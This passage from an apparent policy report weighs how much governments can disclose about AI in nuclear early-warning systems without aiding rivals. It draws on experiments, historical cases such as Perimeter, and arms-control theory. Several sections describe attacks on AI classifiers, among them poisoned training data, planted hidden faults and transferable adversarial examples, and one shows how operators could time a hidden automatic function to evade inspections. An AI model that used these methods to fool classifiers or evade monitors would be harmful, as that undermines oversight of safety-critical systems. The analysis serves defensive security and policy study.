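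| What the rival sees | Likelihood if the state has automated | Likelihood if it has not | Rival's new estimate (from 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement of human control | 80% | 100% | 26% |
| A passed check | 10% | 100% | 4% |
| A statement, where innocent states often keep quiet | 80% | 60% | 36% |
| A failed check, where innocent states fail 5% of the time | 90% | 5% | 89% |

In the third row, secrecy is so habitual that a sudden denial looks suspicious. The last row shows why an innocent government might refuse a check. It would have a one-in-twenty chance of failing by accident, and a failure would leave its rival almost convinced of its guilt. Repeating the statement every year would not help much, since a government that was willing to lie once would probably lie again.

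All of these inputs are the rival's guesses. If its intelligence service thinks the other side could rig the check half the time, a pass lowers the estimate only to about 18 per cent.

### Whether belief leads to safer action

Disclosure reassures a rival only when the truth is better than what the rival had imagined. If the truth is worse, a rival that believes the disclosure can become more dangerous. The hypothetical classifier's performance figures, for example, could give a rival a new reason to fear a mistaken launch. Disclosure could also reveal hostile intentions, for instance if a description of the architecture showed that the software existed to speed up a nuclear strike.

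Disclosure can also reveal weakness. Hart and Goldwater asked in print whether the warning crews could have dealt with a real attack that began while stray data was in the system. They were asking Congress to take the problem seriously, but an aggressive reader could take the same passage as a suggestion to attack at such a moment.

Disclosure may also fail to reassure a rival even when it shows that AI has improved the warning system, because a government that trusts its system more may be readier to launch on warning. Suppose one false warning reaches a leader every ten years, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the leader will launch because of it. AI then cuts false warnings to one every fifty years. If the leader's new confidence raises the chance of launching on each one to 10 per cent, the yearly risk of a mistaken launch doubles, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. Even a rise to 5 per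 cent would cancel out the improvement. A rival that believes the system has improved should therefore still ask whether the other government has become more willing to act on its warnings.

These figures are invented, and the effect could be the opposite. Optimists argue that accurate, early warning gives leaders time to think, and a leader who trusts the system to catch a real attack may be more willing to dismiss a doubtful warning. Some historical evidence supports the pessimists. The National Security Archive cites Bruce Blair's view that safeguards weakened after American planners adopted an option to launch under attack in the late 1970s. Before then, he argued, the safeguards had required confirmation that an attack was in progress or had already occurred.

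### States that want their automation known

The reassurance argument also assumes that a state wants its rivals to stop worrying. A state that uses nuclear threats to get its way may prefer them to worry more. For example, if a Russian computer will launch nuclear weapons when NATO crosses a line, NATO cannot count on Russia's leader backing down.

In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested this idea on the British public and members of Parliament. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. They then read that he had explicitly threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In one version of the threat, Putin kept control of the launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning sensors detected NATO missiles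 or strike aircraft. Members of the public read one version, and the MPs read both in random order.

The researchers ran the experiment three times. For the second and third runs they made the test harder by removing a sentence which stressed that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The table gives the difference that automation made, compared with an explicit threat under human control:

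| | Public, September 2023 (800 people) | Public, February 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, October 2024 (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would fire if NATO crossed the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (0.56 points) |
| Opposition to crossing the line | Higher | No significant difference | Higher (0.18 on a 7-point scale) |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (1.6 points) |

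In the first run, 20 per cent of those who read the automated threat strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, against 10.9 per cent of those who read the other threat. MPs were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated, although they did not think Russia was any more likely to fire. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought backing down from an automated threat would be easier to justify to voters. A sample of 117 MPs and effects this small are weak grounds for either explanation.

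In the experiments in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), everyone who read the automated threat also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. In practice Putin would have to convince his targets of this, which Schwartz and Horowitz concede would be difficult. A state is unlikely to share its source code, for fear of exposing a weakness, and it could falsely claim to have automated. The experiments therefore show that automation gives a threat some extra force once the target believes the automation is real. They also concern automating the decision to launch, and Schwartz and Horowitz leave the effects of automating early warning to future research.

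If states automated their forces only for leverage, a denial would be stronger evidence of human control than the earlier example implied, because a state that had automated to frighten others would want to say so. If such a state would declare human control only 40 per cent of the time, instead of 80, the declaration would lower the rival's estimate of the chance that it had automated from 30 per cent to about 15.

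The one well-known precedent, a Soviet system called Perimeter or Dead Hand, was kept secret. The Soviet Union developed it in the 1980s because it feared that an American strike on its leaders would prevent it from retaliating. Once switched on, the system monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected them and could not reach the leadership, it passed launch authority to a few officers in a deep bunker, who could fire rockets that would transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos. The Archive noted in 2012 that only Russian declassification could show how the system later developed.

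Blair described Perimeter publicly only after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and he was uneasy that a launch depended on so few people and so much automation. The secrecy is puzzling, because a guarantee of retaliation cannot deter an enemy who has never heard of it. One explanation is that Perimeter was partly meant to reassure Soviet leaders, who had less reason to launch on a doubtful warning if they were sure their forces could retaliate after their deaths. Whatever the motive, the precedent gives a rival grounds to suspect that a state might automate in secret. Because officers in the bunker still had to launch the rockets, Moscow could also have truthfully declared throughout that a human would make every decision to use nuclear weapons.

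## What disclosure could give away

A truthful statement that officers had to launch Perimeter's rockets would have cost Moscow very little, because an American war planner could have done nothing with it. Other facts are more useful to an enemy. An account of AI in early warning could do four kinds of harm, and the invented country with four satellites, six radars and one classifier shows roughly where each begins:

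| Harm | What a rival would learn | Level at which it begins |
|---|---|---|
| Blind spots | What the system detects poorly or gets wrong | Architecture, for gaps in sensor coverage; measured performance, for the classifier's errors |
| Vulnerabilities | How someone could deceive or disable the system | Architecture, in outline; the model, in detail |
| Targeting information | Which sensors, links and sites matter most | Architecture |
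| Intelligence sources | What the state has observed, and by what means | Training data |

### Error rates and blind spots

The invented country reported that its classifier put 4 of 2,000 real launches on the second list. That average miss rate of 0.2 per cent would not help an attacker, but the country added that all four missiles had short-burning engines, which might. If only 40 of the 2,000 test launches used such engines, the miss rate for them was 10 per cent, fifty times the average. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 24 per cent, and the officer could still find the track on the second list or learn of the launch from radar. Even so, a rival would have learned something useful for deciding which missile to build next.

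*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US State Department, lists shortcomings in training data and adversary action against AI systems as separate technical challenges. Disclosing where the training data is weak combines the two, because an adversary can then choose the kind of attack that the data covers worst.

A rival that fears a mistaken launch needs to know what share of false tracks get through. In the invented country that share is 3 per cent, and the government could publish it without breaking down the missed launches. The 1980 Senate report similarly published counts of false alerts, with a separate classified version. The conditions that produce false alarms are more sensitive than the count, because someone might try to reproduce them.

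How long the harm lasts depends on the cause. Developers may be able to correct an error in months by retraining the classifier, but a gap in satellite coverage remains until the government launches another satellite.

### What the model would add

The Federation of American Scientists warns that AI gives attackers more ways into NC3. Poisoned training data or altered code can plant a hidden fault in a model. Adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a model err, could distort the analysis of warning data. The memo does not estimate how much easier these attacks are for someone who has the model.

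The best evidence comes from ordinary image classifiers. An attacker who has the model can calculate how its score responds to each change in a picture and use this to find a change that produces a wrong answer. An attacker without the model has to send it pictures and learn from the replies, or build a substitute. A substitute can work because models that learn the same task often make similar mistakes. Having the model generally saves a lot of effort, but attacks can succeed without it. In 2017 Nicolas Papernot and colleagues trained a substitute for a commercial service's model without seeing inside it, using the service's answers to their queries about handwritten digits. The images they designed to fool the substitute also fooled the service's model 84 per cent of the time.

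That figure probably does not apply to missile warning. The commercial service answered every query, but a rival that launches a missile does not see the score on the warning officer's screen. The researchers could also alter a digital image however they liked, whereas physics limits what a rival can change about a missile. Both differences make secrecy more valuable for a warning classifier than for an online one. Releasing the model would remove much of that advantage, because the rival could then privately run as many trials as it wanted without launching anything.

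### What the training data would add

A state's training data is partly a record of its intelligence collection. The 2,000 real launches in the invented country's data might include a test that the rival believed nobody had seen. The brightness of the recorded exhaust would indicate how sensitive the satellites are, and a track that starts unusually early might show that another sensor had detected the launch. If an ally had supplied some of the records, releasing them would expose the ally's sensors too.

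Simulated data, such as the scenarios that developers add for other countries' new weapons, can be just as revealing. If the disclosed data included an accurate simulation of a missile that a rival had designed but never flown, the rival would know that it had a spy or a compromised network, and would start looking. If the rival then found a source inside its design bureau, the government that disclosed the data may never be able to replace that source, even though it could retrain its classifier.

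Releasing the model while withholding its training data could still expose some of that data, because some models retain traces of individual training examples. The Federation of American Scientists lists leaks of secret data among the ways attackers could exploit AI tools once they are in use. A small classifier that works on a few dozen track features probably retains much less than a large language model, but its owner would have to test that before relying on the assumption.

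### Targets in a conventional war

The invented country's architecture statement revealed that all warning data passes through one centre. Schneider (2026) argues that highly centralised nodes for processing information or giving commands make a network more efficient but can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation. A rival that knows about such a node knows where a single successful attack would do the most damage. The same statement might have discouraged an attack if it had described several centres, each able to take over from the others.

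The rival might also attack the centre without intending to start a nuclear war. *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) points out that the United States openly uses the same satellites and radars to warn of a nuclear strike and to trigger defences against conventional missiles. In a regional war, China might disable an American warning satellite so that its conventional missiles could get past those defences. Washington could mistake the loss of the satellite for preparation for a nuclear attack, an error the paper calls "misinterpreted warning".

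Washington might also judge the attack correctly and still escalate. American strategy includes destroying an enemy's nuclear forces to limit the damage they could do, which requires sophisticated sensors and communications. If the United States were losing these one by one, its leaders might feel they had to act before they lost the option. Acton and colleagues call this the damage-limitation window. Likewise, they write that the United States might attack Russia's warning radars to protect its own satellites, because the radars also track objects in space, and Moscow could mistake that for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces.

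Kroenig and Massa reject this argument in *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* They consider its "use it or lose it" logic false, and note that states have often used systems with both nuclear and conventional roles without accidentally causing a nuclear war. The war in Ukraine gives them some support. Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir in May 2024. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked five Russian airbases and reportedly hit nuclear-capable bombers, according to Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*. Russia did not respond to either attack with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow had no reason to expect a Ukrainian nuclear strike to follow, and it would have found an American attack on the same radar much harder to dismiss.

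Disclosure could therefore increase or reduce this risk. Telling a rival that a processing centre supports both missile defence and nuclear warning makes the centre a more attractive target, but it also warns the rival that attacking it could have terrible consequences. Acton and colleagues report that specialists in China and Russia do not generally regard inadvertent escalation as a serious risk, which suggests the warning might have little effect. A general statement that the system has both roles would warn of the danger without revealing which building or cable to attack.

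Disclosure could also help adversaries target people. Shaw and colleagues, who interviewed 32 experts on nuclear security and technology, describe how AI could combine data from phones, sensors and commercial brokers to work out the routines of an organisation and its staff. Adversaries could then harass, deceive or extort the people responsible for nuclear forces. Publishing a shift pattern or the name of the office that maintains the classifier might add to that danger, but stating that an officer can reject any score does not.

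### Why a rival would keep a weakness secret

If a rival found a weakness through a disclosure, it would have good reason to keep it secret. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) explains that a cyber weapon works only while the victim is unaware of the flaw it exploits, whereas a state can show off its nuclear missiles because an enemy that knows about them still cannot reliably stop them all. The Soviet Union paraded its missiles through Red Square and let American satellites photograph its bases. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's uranium centrifuges took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but the flaws it used were patched within weeks of the attack's discovery.

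This makes a cyber weapon against NC3 nearly useless as a threat. A threat detailed enough to be believed lets the victim find and repair the flaw, while a vague one looks like a bluff. The attacker therefore keeps quiet, and in a crisis the two sides disagree about who would win. The attacker sees no need to back down because it believes it can disable the victim's forces, and the victim stands firm because it trusts a deterrent that may no longer work. Gartzke and Lindsay consider this more dangerous than an attack the victim notices, which might persuade the victim to compromise.

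They allow that an attacker with several ways in, or with an implant in hardware that is hard to reach, could reveal its weapon and briefly exploit the advantage before the victim recovered. But a government deciding what to disclose should usually expect never to learn which of its disclosures did harm. For example, the absence of any known attack based on the 1980 Senate report is weak evidence that the report was harmless.

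States look for such weaknesses. Gartzke and Lindsay describe documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained about CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme to disrupt Soviet command links just before a strike. The details are sketchy, but the programme would have given the United States a reason to study any information it could get about Soviet command systems.

### What players did with a cyber weapon

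*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on a wargame that explored how leaders would behave if they thought they had such a weapon. The 580 players took part online and at universities, military colleges and other sites in several countries. They formed 115 teams, mostly of four to six people, each acting as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear-armed state. In the first scenario, a neighbour of equal strength stirred up an uprising in a border region and sent in its forces. In the second, it invaded and mobilised its nuclear weapons. Each team wrote a plan for each scenario, with no opposing team to respond, so the researchers could compare the plans directly.

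Each team randomly received one of four briefings. A team could have a cyber exploit against the neighbour's NC3, a vulnerability to the neighbour's exploit, both or neither. The exploit had a high probability of success and would stop the victim from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown period. The briefings described the vulnerability in almost the same words as the exploit.

| | Exploit only | Exploit and vulnerability | Vulnerability only | Neither |
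|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | 41% | 38% | 28% | 28% |
| Used the exploit they were given, first scenario | 45% | about half that rate | n/a | n/a |
| Used the exploit they were given, second scenario | 82% | 92% | n/a | n/a |
| Used nuclear weapons, second scenario | 21% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 43 teams wrote plans to disable or destroy the neighbour's nuclear forces, and all but four of those plans included the cyber exploit. The researchers conclude that confidence in a cyber weapon was more dangerous than fear of one. Among players who had only the vulnerability, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said it made them more cautious about using nuclear weapons.

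More worryingly, some vulnerable teams gave lower-ranking commanders authority to launch, or planned to automate the launch, so that the neighbour could not disarm them by cutting their communications. One team authorised its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons for a successful attack on NC3 alone, and intended to tell the neighbour so. A government that believed its disclosures had exposed a weakness might also delegate or automate its launch decisions, so disclosures meant to reassure rivals could lead to the hidden automation they had feared.

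The groups averaged fewer than 30 teams, so 21 per cent means about six teams. The researchers deliberately gave players an extreme weapon, and say a real one would be unlikely to work so well unless the target had a highly centralised system with few backups. The weapon in the game disabled nuclear launches rather than missile warning, and nobody got it from a disclosure, so the game is better evidence of how people use an advantage than of how likely disclosure is to create one.

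Keeping a system secret does not stop a rival from imagining that it has a way in, which weakens the case for secrecy. In the second scenario, a little over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans anyway. Schneider and colleagues recommend spreading functions across more sites and adding alternative links, so that attackers have real reason for doubt. Showing a rival that these backups exist might help, as long as the description does not reveal where they are.

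### If the enemy already knows the system

In the nineteenth century, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed that a cipher should stay secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put this as "the enemy knows the system". On this view, a government has built its warning software badly if it cannot safely reveal how the software works.

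The principle works for ciphers because all the secrecy is in a short, random key that the owner can change in seconds. A warning satellite has no such key. Its weaknesses come from its orbit, its field of view and the faintest heat it can detect, most of which the owner cannot change after launch. A learned model fits the principle hardly better, because the numbers that allow it to recognise a missile also produce its mistakes, and there is no separate key to keep secret. Retraining changes the numbers, but a new model trained on the same data may well make many of the same errors.

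Kerckhoffs's principle is still good advice for designers, because secrets get out. Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, suggest that NC3 operators should assume that someone has already broken in. They point out that Stuxnet reached equipment with no direct connection to outside networks, and that defence contractors are often easier to penetrate than the ministries they serve. A prudent government would make sure its warning system could survive exposure, for example by having people check the classifier against independent sensors. It would still have no reason to disclose the plans, since it cannot be sure that a rival has them or understands them.

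Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, offers a way to decide when openness is worth it. The model asks how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders, which gives four cases:

| | Little help to attackers | Much help to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| **Much help to defenders** | Open source | Information sharing |
| **Little help to defenders** | Public domain | Military |

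Publishing a flaw in widely used software helps defenders because thousands of users need to learn about it and install the repair. A military command already knows who its defenders are and can order them to make the repair, so publication adds little for them. Swire also stresses that a concealed defence can be decisive against an enemy who gets only one attempt, whereas hackers can probe a firewall repeatedly until they discover what its owner was hiding.

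An attacker would have essentially one attempt at a nuclear first strike, so the classifier's weak points clearly belong in the military case. The surrounding computer networks are less clear-cut, because intruders can probe them every day in peacetime and obscurity will protect them less. For the United States, the fact that warning software uses machine learning belongs in the public domain.

Swire's model covers how a disclosure helps attackers and defenders, but it leaves out the benefit that motivates this kind of disclosure, which is reassuring the potential attacker. A release that didn't help the defenders could still be worth making if it prevented a panicked launch.

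Secrecy can also create risks. A rival that cannot learn about a warning system openly has more reason to break into it. Acton and colleagues warn that the victim may mistake code meant only to collect intelligence for code meant to cause damage. In a crisis, an attempt to find out whether the other side had automated its forces could look like an attempt to disable them.

### Faults that secrecy hides from the owner

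Secrecy can also keep a government from finding its own mistakes. According to a story that Gartzke and Lindsay repeat, Ronald Reagan watched the 1983 film *WarGames*, in which a teenager hacks into NORAD, and asked his staff whether it could happen. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that the problem was much worse than the president thought. People inside the government understood the danger, but apparently the president asked about it only because of the film. Reagan then ordered reviews that led to a classified directive on computer security the following year.

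Closed reviews had found serious faults before then. In 1979 a Strategic Air Command group called the warning and communications systems "fragile" and open to electronic interference and sabotage. Two years later a wider Pentagon study found major deficiencies in warning, attack assessment and the links to the nuclear forces. These examples, which also come from Gartzke and Lindsay, show that a government can find its weaknesses without publishing them. Finding them doesn't guarantee that they get fixed, however, and the public summary of a 2015 audit still referred to "known capability gaps or deficiencies".

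AI may make internal review harder. Wehsener and colleagues found that policymakers' unfamiliarity with the technology kept them from identifying ways to evaluate it. If only the developer and a few cleared officials can examine a classifier, they may all share the same wrong assumption about its training data. The main remedy is to let more people inside the government test the classifier, for example under simulated attack, as the Federation of American Scientists proposes. A team from another agency, with full access and a reason to find faults, would provide much of the scrutiny that open-source software gets from strangers, without revealing the results to rivals.

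### Where serious risk begins

Disclosing policy statements and lists of functions carries little risk. A rival would learn that a classifier exists, which a competent intelligence service will already suspect, but not how to get past it. Describing the human role is nearly as safe if the government discloses only rules, such as the officer's right to open every track and reject any score. Disclosing the exact score at which a track moves to the second list is riskier, because an attacker could aim to stay below it.

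The risk of disclosing a system's architecture depends on the detail and on the country. Large radars are visible anyway, and saying that the software scores satellite and radar data separately reveals little, but naming the links that have no backup would reveal a lot, especially in a small or centralised system. The risk of publishing performance figures also depends on the detail. An overall false-alarm rate is fairly safe to publish, but a table of missed launches by missile type, region or weather would reveal the system's blind spots.

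Releasing the working model or its training data in almost any form carries serious risk. A rival could use the model to rehearse an attack in private, and releasing the data could also make the state lose intelligence sources it cannot rebuild.

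## When a level of disclosure exists that both sides can accept

The safest disclosures do little to convince a rival, because the details that would convince it would also help it attack. Arms control negotiators have long faced the same problem, since an inspection that confirms a state is keeping its word can also reveal how to attack it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) develops a formal theory of when a workable middle level of disclosure exists.

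Coe and Vaynman ask why rival states seldom limit their forces in step, when doing so could keep the same balance of power and save much of the money they spend on arms. States spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, or 2.2 per cent of world output. The usual explanation is that each side expects the other to cheat in secret, but Coe and Vaynman reply that a state can prove it isn't cheating by letting the other side look wherever it likes. They conclude that a good theory has to explain why states refuse to allow this.

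### What a deal requires

The model has two states, one that might build new weapons and a rival that wants to prevent this. In each round, the rival either takes some costly action, such as an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own, or offers to settle their dispute. The first state decides whether to allow monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it then chooses whether to spend money on the new weapons. An attempt may take several rounds to succeed, and until then the rival has only some chance of detecting it, which monitoring increases. When the attempt succeeds, the rival learns of it immediately, because a newly armed state wants others to know.

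Opening up may also show the rival where the state's forces are weak, which would help the rival in a war or an arms race. Without a deal, the state therefore stays closed. As Coe and Vaynman explain in their appendix, it does so to protect its prospects in a conflict, not to conceal a weapons programme, which both sides in the model already expect. The main results hold when they extend the model to two states that can both arm.

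In a deal, the state gives up the new weapons and the rival makes it a better offer, which the rival withdraws if it detects cheating. Sometimes the rival's own spies and satellites are good enough to police this, and the state can remain closed. If they are not, the state has to open up, and the deal must then meet two requirements:

- **Transparency:** the rival must be likely enough to detect cheating that cheating does not pay.
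- **Security:** what the rival learns must not be so useful that it would rather exploit the information than keep the deal.

Transparency sets a minimum level of openness and security sets a maximum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no deal is possible.

In the model, if monitoring revealed only whether the state was complying, the two sides could always make a deal, however much the state could gain by cheating. With perfect monitoring, the rival would catch cheating immediately and could respond as quickly as it would have without a deal, so neither side would lose anything by trying one. The obstacle to arms control in the model is therefore the other information that monitoring reveals, not distrust alone.

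How much else inspectors learn depends on where they have to go. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but, as Coe and Vaynman note, not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. Access to those bases could have helped the United States choose targets, and a missile-warning centre is more like the bases than the reactors.

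### Two versions of the classifier

Apart from discounting of future payoffs and a small correction, the two requirements for an open deal come down to this:

Transparency: [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Security: E ≤ S − (λG − k)

Here S is what the two sides together save by having the deal. A secret attempt to cheat costs k, has a chance λ of succeeding in a given year and brings a gain of G if it does, so the expected profit from one attempt is λG − k. The chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded is τ, and E is what the rival would gain in a conflict from the information it had seen.

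Suppose the invented country promises that an officer will confirm every warning before its nuclear forces go on alert. It could cheat by secretly letting the classifier alert the forces directly, so that it could launch its missiles sooner. Assume that the deal saves 100 units of value, and that a secret attempt to cheat uses up 5 units and has a 10 per cent chance of gaining 600. The expected net gain from cheating is 0.1 × 600 − 5, or 55 units.

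A country caught cheating can lose at most the 100 that the deal saves. The deal deters cheating only if (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 100 is at least 55, so the rival needs at least a 50 per cent chance of detecting it. The country also has to receive at least 55 from the deal, or it would do better to shut out the monitors and automate openly. That leaves at most 45 for the rival. If the information is worth more than 45 to the rival in a conflict, the rival will break the deal and use it.

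The system could be built as a stand-alone classifier that runs on its own computer and only scores satellite tracks for the officer. An integrated version would also combine radar data with intelligence reports and help guide missile defences.

| What the rival may see | Stand-alone: chance of detection | Stand-alone: worth to rival | Integrated: chance of detection | Integrated: worth to rival |
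|---|---|---|---|---|
| A written account of the human role | 5% | 0 | 5% | 0 |
| An officer handling test tracks | 30% | 5 | 20% | 15 |
| The classifier's links and activity logs | 70% | 20 | 40% | 60 |
| The model and every system that uses its output | 95% | 50 | 80% | 150 |

For the stand-alone classifier, showing the links and logs satisfies both requirements. No level of disclosure does so for the integrated classifier. Its output goes to so many places that the logs would give the rival only a 40 per cent chance of finding a hidden connection to the nuclear forces, and they would also reveal a good deal about missile defence. Access to everything would make detection likely, but would raise disclosure to more than three times the level that security allows. The engineers who decide what else to connect to a classifier may therefore unintentionally determine whether their government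 can ever prove how it uses the classifier.

Real governments could not calculate these values, but they do make the underlying judgement. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered the United States three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, but Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political decisions about how much uncertainty to accept. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the one kind that needed intrusive inspection.

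### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods, the most striking of which is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. To prove the suspension, it would have had to let inspectors into Saddam Hussein's palaces and into the Special Security Office, whose job was to hide the weapons programmes and protect Saddam. Meanwhile the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

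Almost all the inspections that Iraq obstructed were at sites like these, and in captured recordings Saddam and his officials discuss whether admitting inspectors would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. A state that had automated nothing in its warning centre would still have plenty to hide there, and if it refused to open the centre, a rival could make the same mistake and conclude that it was hiding automation.

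Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them without inspections. Aircraft were harder to limit because factories could switch quickly from civilian to military models. France wanted inspections to make sure that Germany stayed weak, but Britain resisted them. British stocks of war material had run so low that the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to help defend France against Germany, and inspections would have shown the French how poorly equipped it was to keep that promise. A state may therefore hide a weakness from its friends as well as its enemies. An ally that relies on American missile warning would have its own reasons to study a disclosed error rate closely.

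The Cold War offers broader evidence. The CIA warned in a 1951 report that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviets to hide things but would also expose more American secrets. Most of the agreements that followed covered weapons each side could count by satellite. The main exception was the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of missiles on mobile launchers that were hard to track by satellite. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. The final treaty had narrower inspections. American officials had also devised a sensor for a missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Devices that filter information like this can make a deal possible by raising the maximum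 disclosure a side can accept.

These cases are good evidence that governments noticed the tradeoff and let it shape what they would accept, because much of the evidence comes from records in which officials had no public audience to impress. The cases are weaker evidence that the tradeoff decided the outcome. The second round of INF talks began in the same month that Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, so the change of leader may explain some of what Coe and Vaynman attribute to better inspections. They acknowledge that records of internal Soviet discussions are harder to find. They also calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure is the total for rivalries in which the tradeoff appeared, not the amount the tradeoff caused.

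The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but agreed to limit missiles in 1972, and there are two rival explanations for the change. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, credit a change in the missiles. In the early 1960s Soviet nuclear missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites, so an outsider could not easily tell a weapon from a space programme. By the early 1970s the weapons were in silos, and the space rockets had grown larger and looked different.

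### Where warning software falls

Vaynman and Volpe argue that technology affects arms control in two ways. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. When it is low, a state needs more information to detect cheating, which raises the minimum in Coe and Vaynman's terms. Integration is how widely a technology is used across military forces and the civilian economy. When it is high, an inspector who comes to see one system learns about many others, so security permits less access. The combinations give four outcomes:

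| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects (long-range missiles from 1970) | Deals with restricted inspections or none (warships, aircraft) |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Deals with intrusive inspections of a narrow activity (production of nuclear fuel) | "Dead zone" (cyber weapons, drones, satellites from 1970) |

They tested this on 24 technologies, which they divided into 29 episodes because some technologies moved between categories. Of the five in the dead zone, only biotechnology produced an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, and it has major verification problems. Anti-satellite weapons are another example from the dead zone. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock to sabotage it, and in the late 1970s Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons.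 The Americans said it was a civilian vehicle but struggled to find a way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might help, but that the information they disclosed could create an unacceptable risk.

Vaynman and Volpe's study does not cover warning software, because it excludes technologies that only support weapons, such as communications. They would expect most of these technologies to be in the dead zone, but add that states have had little to gain from limiting them anyway, so the absence of agreements would be weak evidence of that. Their distinction between military and civilian uses also needs adjusting, since nobody is likely to mistake a missile-warning classifier for a civilian product. A rival wants to tell software that advises an officer from software that acts alone, or a filter that labels tracks from one that deletes them.

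These look identical from outside, and an engineer could turn one into the other in minutes by changing a setting. Vaynman and Volpe say that slow conversion from civilian to military use makes detection easier, so warning software scores about as badly as a technology can on their first variable.

Updates make this worse because operators can add or remove a function between visits. Suppose a monitor visits the stand-alone classifier once a year and has a 70 per cent chance of finding a hidden automatic function if it is installed at the time. If operators install the function for only three months of the year, and the visit comes on a random day, the chance of detection is 0.7 × 0.25, or 17.5 per cent, well below the 50 per cent minimum in the example. If the operators know the date in advance, the chance could be close to zero. More frequent visits would help, but the monitor would see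 more of the building each time.

Integration depends on the system. A small filter that sorts infrared tracks for one screen has few other uses, so it may be closer to a nuclear fuel plant than to a cyber weapon. A rival would need to look closely but would not see much else. The fused picture that the Defense Innovation Unit wants belongs in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI as a whole to fall there too, and *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which combines their theory with Coe and Vaynman's, also finds arms control for AI in general unlikely to succeed. Both predictions are about AI as a general technology, so they leave more room for an agreement on one narrow filter.

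Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states might do better to regulate behaviour than technology, by watching what others do instead of what they own. The drawback is that states detect a violation only after it has done damage. They therefore cannot wait to see whether a computer launches a missile, but they can observe some earlier steps. When American aircraft took off during the false alarm of November 1979, for example, a rival could have learned that something had gone wrong without access to NORAD's computers.

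### Confidence in a process

Coe and Vaynman's theory is about weapons that a state would like to have. A promise to keep an officer in the warning process differs from a promise to limit such weapons in several ways, most of which make it easier to find a level of disclosure that both sides can accept.

A country that secretly automated its alerts would also increase its own risk of being drawn into a war by mistake, so it has less to gain by cheating. If this cuts the gain in the example from 600 to 250, the expected profit from cheating falls to 20, the minimum chance of detection falls to about 11 per cent, and the rival can safely see information worth up to 80. A deal on the integrated classifier, which was impossible before, now requires only a demonstration in which an officer handles test tracks. When the temptation to cheat is lower, the rival needs to see less and the country can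 safely show more. This won't apply to every state, because a government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike, as the Soviet Union did when it built Perimeter, still has a lot to gain from automation.

Disclosure can also reassure a rival partially. An arms limit that falls short of the minimum fails because the state will cheat, but a disclosure that lowers a rival's estimate of hidden automation from 30 per cent to 26, as in the earlier calculation, does a little good even though it could never support a treaty. Such a disclosure is still fully subject to the security limit.

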